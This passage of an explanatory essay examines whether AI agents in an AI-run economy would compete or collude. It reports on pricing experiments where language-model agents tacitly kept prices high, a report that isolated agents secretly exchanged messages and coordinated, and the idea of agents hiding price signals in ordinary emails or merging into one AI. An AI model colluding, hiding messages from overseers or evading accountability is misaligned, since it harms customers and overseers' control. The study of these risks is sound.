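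Other rules could make monopoly less likely. Laws that let customers take their data to a rival, or that require different systems to work together, help new companies enter the market. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, consider weakening the patents and trade secrets that protect large data systems, though they accept that this might reduce total output. They also suggest special taxes on the biggest digital companies, since the winner among many similar firms may owe its success largely to luck.

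### What would happen to political power?

Much of people's power comes from knowing things that others need. Brynjolfsson and Benzell show this with a wholesaler who supplies a shop. The shopkeeper knows what local customers want, so the two must bargain, and each gets half the revenue. Like the café managers, both therefore put in too little effort. Then sensors and AI give the wholesaler everything the shopkeeper knew. Now the wholesaler can simply pay her for her work. Scaled to a shop that first earns $80,000, the model gives these results:

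| | Both bargain | Wholesaler has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Wholesaler's gain after the cost of effort | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Shopkeeper's pay | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Shopkeeper's gain after the cost of effort | $30,000 | 0 |

The total gain rises from $60,000 to $80,000, but all of it goes to the wholesaler. The shopkeeper works twice as hard for the same pay, and she has lost her bargaining power because nobody needs what she knows.

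Citizens could lose power over governments for a similar reason. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson argues that industrialisation helped democracy emerge because countries did better with educated and free populations. If AI did the work, a country could compete without such populations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that people who expect AI to make decisions may put less effort into education, and education tends to go together with political participation and stable democracy.

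Large companies already have some power over governments. In the 1980s Walmart told the town of Independence, Iowa, that it would build a shop nearby if it couldn't build one there, and the mayor felt he had to agree. In its first full year the shop sold $10 million of goods, but the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million, so most of the shop's sales had probably been taken from other shops. A dozen local businesses closed over the next four years. But Independence could have refused, and its shoppers could still choose where to shop.

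In a market economy, a critic who loses her job can look for another employer, and a newspaper that one printer refuses can try another. Under a single planner, neither would have an alternative. Trotsky, who helped found the Soviet state, later observed that where the state is the only employer, opposition means slow starvation. An AI planner could target people much more precisely than Soviet officials did, for example by refusing one person a train ticket or a flat without inconveniencing her neighbours. It would probably also control what people read, since, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note, AI systems increasingly choose and summarise the information that reaches the public.

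Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the danger depends less on centralisation than on whether anyone can hold the centre to account. They mention citizens' assemblies and public funds that would share out the profits from AI. An elected assembly could decide how many points a tractor and a pump are worth in the plan. But the assembly would need a way to make the planner comply, and a planner that also ran the police and the army could ignore it.

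Mistakes would be harder to correct too. Bostrom points out that when one state ruins its economy today, others overtake it, its people leave, foreign technology trickles in, and its neighbours show that life could be better. None of this could happen if a single planner ran the world, and good surveillance might let such a planner stay in power indefinitely. A well-meaning planner might keep different societies going under its rule to reduce the risk.

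The precautions Forethought recommends have to come earlier. It wants governments to make sure that no single person can command enough military AI to stage a coup, and to buy that AI from several suppliers, which they can do only while several exist. It also wants independent groups to test AI systems for hidden loyalties, and developers to share their most capable systems with several outside bodies.

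## Would many AI agents compete, or act as one?

A thousand AI agents with a thousand owners could still price tin as a single monopolist would. They might learn that undercutting one another lowers their profits, make the same choices because they are copies of one model, or agree to act together and perhaps even merge. Buying AI from several suppliers likewise protects a government only if the systems don't act together.

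### Learning not to undercut

Firms collude when they keep prices above the level that competition would produce. Competition law generally prohibits this only if the firms have an agreement, but rivals can get the same result without communicating if each expects the others to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market that shows this incentive. Four firms sell similar products that cost $1 to make. If they compete, each charges about $1.33 and earns 8 cents a round per potential customer. If all four charge the monopoly price of $2.05, each earns 20 cents. A firm that cuts its price to $1.50 while the others hold theirs earns 34 cents, or 14 more. But if its rivals then start to compete, it earns 8 cents a round instead of 20, so two rounds of retaliation cost it more than it gained.

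In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn to collude. They simulated two firms that set prices by Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions, records how well each one works in each situation, and gradually settles on the best. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they charged more than competing firms would. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while before both returned to the high price. But such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them.

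Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 run both firms in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival also being an AI. Competing firms would have charged 1.47, and a monopolist 1.92.

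The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. Agents told to do nothing to undermine profitability earned nearly as much as a monopolist. When the instructions instead added that a lower price usually sells more, the average price was about 1.69, still well above the competitive level. The first group already knew that lower prices sell more, since they said so every time the researchers asked. Changing the emphasis of the instructions was therefore enough to change what customers paid.

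Avoiding a price war was part of the reason. When Fish and colleagues restarted the simulations from early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agents set substantially higher prices. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits hardly changed the average price. In theory, this should have reduced collusion, because later retaliation matters less to agents that give more weight to immediate profit.

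A February 2026 repeat of the experiment used GPT-5.2 with the instruction that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, and profits were a little under halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2 still colluded, though apparently less than GPT-4 had.

Agents can also collude as buyers. In simulated auctions, two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, so competition should have left them with almost no profit. Each earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average when their instructions pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6 per cent when the instructions pointed out that higher bids win more often. If a planner let AI agents bid for its steel and they learned to bid low, the price would be too low and the planner would underestimate how scarce steel was.

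Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found another way for programs to end up colluding, in simulated financial trading. As Hadfield and Koh explain, the programs learned by trial and error, and could infer one another's trades only from price movements. If a program buys heavily and the price then falls for an unrelated reason, it may learn to avoid heavy buying, even if such trades are good on average. After enough accidents like this, all the programs trade cautiously and earn higher profits. The market price then probably reflects less of their information.

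This can happen without any program punishing another, so an investigator who looked only for retaliation would miss it. Forcing programs to experiment more might help. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggesting that it pushes prices towards the competitive level.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

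### Do different models compete harder?

Rival firms will often buy their AI from different companies. Lee tested whether this prevents collusion by giving the four sellers in his market different combinations of models. He used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning turned down as far as possible: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each combination played 20 runs of 200 rounds. In this table, 0 per cent means the profit of competing firms and 100 per cent the profit of a monopoly:

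| Sellers | Profit, from competition (0%) to monopoly (100%) | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Mixing two models didn't reliably help customers, and the combination of Gemini and Claude was the most collusive. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped reacting, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at a high price.

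The market with one of each model came close to competition, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. This result is better supported than those for the pairs, which could be due to chance given the number of combinations tested. Lee also warns that larger models may behave differently. But if the pattern holds, two suppliers may be too few to keep a market competitive.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, found much fiercer competition. Their simulated labour market, AI-Work, resembles a website for freelancers. In each round an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve its skills, and the platform chooses winners by price and reputation. They tested eight language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek 3.1. The most successful was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose winning bids averaged 55 per cent of the client's budget.

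When the platform published the previous round's winning prices, the agents used them to undercut one another. Across a range of market designs, winning bids late in the simulation averaged 61 per cent of the budget with published prices and 71 per cent without. The agents also trained less, because they had less to gain from being good at the job.

In the pricing experiments, by contrast, agents could see every rival's price and still kept prices high. The number of competitors probably explains part of the difference. With one rival, an agent knows who cut the price and can retaliate. In AI-Work, many agents competed for each job, and one won all of it. Economists have long expected collusion to be harder with more firms, and experiments with people support this. AI-Work also gave agents no way to talk to each other, so it can't show whether they would have formed a cartel if they could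 have talked.

But competition on price doesn't guarantee many competitors. An AI agent can do several jobs at once, so the agent with the best reputation can take most of the work. Chiu and colleagues tested this with simple agents that acted at random, measuring inequality from 0 (all agents get the same) to 1 (one agent gets everything). Inequality was 0.70 when every job needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 different skills, because agents could specialise.

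### Rules against collusion

An owner could tell an agent not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in *Institutional AI* (2026), using a market in which two firms decide how much of two goods to produce. In earlier experiments with this market, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents had split it without communicating, with each agent giving up the good its rival could make more cheaply. This lowers production costs but gives each firm a monopoly.

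The new experiments used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lee reports that instructing the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside mechanism that enforced the ban did. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Enforcement is harder in court than in a simulation, because the firms may not have intended to collude. It can also be unclear whom to blame. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini kept prices high, but Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. Fining the firm that led prices up would therefore punish the one that gained least from the collusion. American officials don't intend to excuse the owners. In May 2026 Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

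### When the agents are copies

All 220 Gemini sellers in Lee's experiment opened at exactly $3.00. In four of the runs with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed there, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. The agents described this as a stable, cooperative outcome. So copies of the same model can settle on the same bad choice, even when it leaves both them and their customers worse off.

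An economy normally benefits when people make different mistakes. Suppose 100 factories each have an agent with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to expand. If the agents' errors are independent, the chance that more than 20 factories make this mistake is less than one in a thousand. If all the agents are copies that read the same data and always agree, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 factories expand by mistake.

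Hadfield and Koh compare this risk to the Flash Crash of 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse. A central planner could make an equally large mistake, but people would at least know who made it.

Different models can also share a bias. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft, in which AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. In one version, each customer's agent had to find the lowest price for certain dishes at a restaurant with certain amenities, such as live music. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost as well as possible. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the leading models still did better than a shopper who chose the cheapest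 menu without checking the amenities.

When the list of options grew from three businesses to a hundred, the benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as great an advantage as offering better quality.

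If most customers used such agents, restaurants would invest in faster replies instead of better food, even though no customer asked for that. Thousands of independent owners on both sides of the market would not prevent this. Bansal and colleagues suspect that their market's design caused some of these failures. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may shop more carefully.

A company that sells pricing agents might profit from their similarity. Hadfield and Koh point out that it could sell agents that are good at keeping prices high when they compete with copies of themselves. Each customer would have an innocent reason to buy the most profitable agent, but together the customers would form a cartel without discussing it. Copies can also cooperate by recognising each other's code, as in the program equilibria described earlier.

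But copies of the same model can still compete. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price, after a series of one-cent cuts. Instructions also affect prices. When Fish and colleagues matched an agent given more collusive instructions against one given less collusive instructions, the less collusive agent charged less and earned more. The more collusive agent charged less than it had against an agent with the same instructions, though prices remained above the competitive level. Owners who want to beat their rivals therefore have a reason to give their agents different data and instructions.

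### Agreements and mergers

AI agents could also make explicit agreements. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that one developer's supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and acted together. Agents with rival owners would have less in common but might still find a cartel profitable. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents may be able to cheat in ways people can't detect. For example, two smelters' agents could hide a message about prices in an ordinary email about delivery dates.

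A cartel has to stop its members from cheating. AIs might avoid this problem by merging. In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that two AIs with different goals could jointly build a new AI that pursues a compromise between those goals, and give it their resources.

Suppose two AIs each control $100 billion of factories, and each spends $30 billion guarding against the other. If they merged, they would have $60 billion more to spend on what they both want. Hadfield and Koh make a related point about a single agent, which might change its own goals if it expected the change to achieve more of what it wants now. If enough AIs merged, the economy would again have one decision-maker, without any AI having to defeat the others.

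To merge, each AI would have to be sure that the new one pursued the agreed compromise and that its partner hadn't kept anything back. This may be easier for programs that can inspect each other than for people, but today even developers can't reliably tell what a language model is trying to achieve. The two AIs, rather than the owners, would also need to control the factories. An agent that runs a can factory for its owner has no right to give the factory away, and owners who wanted to combine their businesses would need the usual approval for a merger. Mergers between AIs are therefore a danger mainly if people have already lost control of what the AIs own.

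### What if bargaining cost almost nothing?

Agreements between agents can also be good for everyone. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people could settle problems such as pollution by making deals. Suppose a power station and its coal mine would together gain $40,000 from burning a load of coal, but the smoke would do $50 worth of harm to each of 1,000 households. If each household paid the companies $45 not to burn the coal, each would be $5 better off, and the companies would together be $5,000 better off. In practice nobody would organise 1,000 households to save $5 each, but their AI agents might negotiate the deal in seconds.

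In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make it much cheaper to search for partners, negotiate and write contracts. People might also use markets that are too laborious today because everyone must describe their preferences in detail. In such an economy, agents would use contracts to settle many problems that now seem to require a tax or a plan. They also mention dangers, such as sellers who obscure their prices and agents that flood the market with enquiries, and they leave open whether people would gain overall.

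But easy communication won't make agents honest. Each household would do best if its agent claimed that the household didn't mind the smoke and let the others pay. Easier bargaining would also help cartels, because twenty tin mines could agree on a price as easily as 1,000 households could agree on a payment.

Owners might also make their agents too stubborn. Hadfield and Koh recall Thomas Schelling's observation that a person can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are. Choosing an AI's preferences is easier than finding a suitably stubborn employee. Suppose a mine and a power station could together gain $40,000 from a sale, and each owner tells its agent to accept no less than $30,000 of that. The agents will never agree, and the gain is lost.

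Better agents may also take advantage of worse ones. One experiment that Hadfield and Koh cite found that some AI agents got much better deals than others. People who could afford only a weak agent might pay more for everything.

Unlimited searching doesn't guarantee a good match either. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which each person has an AI "clone" that looks for a partner among an unlimited number of other clones. The clones represent their owners slightly inaccurately, so if enough characteristics matter, people find better matches by meeting just two others in person.

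### Identity, contracts and liability

Trade between strangers depends on institutions that barely exist for AI agents. A company must register before it can sue or be sued, and partners would hesitate to sign a contract with a company that couldn't do either. Hadfield and Koh think agents need something similar. They suggest the law could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company responsible for whatever it does.

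Assigning liability for an AI agent's actions is hard because courts rarely hold people liable for actions they couldn't have foreseen or prevented. If an owner tells an agent to "go make $1 million" and it defrauds a supplier, the owner may plausibly say she never expected it. Some of the blame might belong to the agent's developer.

The law could also treat an AI agent as a legal person, like a company, that can be sued in its own name. The agent would then need its own assets, or a court would have nothing to seize. But once AIs can own assets, they could come to own factories as well as manage them, and an agreement between two of them to merge would be a real possibility.

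Agents will also need a record of how they have behaved. A mine is more likely to deliver on time if future customers can see when it has been late. Yet Hadfield and Koh point out that longer records aren't always better. If customers all choose the few agents with long, spotless records, new agents can't win customers, which would concentrate the market. A permanent blacklist might also punish an agent for an accident. And if agents can falsify or delete their records, the records may not deter bad behavior.

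Governments could go further and license agents for particular kinds of work, such as law or finance, or allow them to trade only on platforms that regulators can monitor. A good register could also help detect false competition, such as a hundred bidders that all have one owner or run on the same model.
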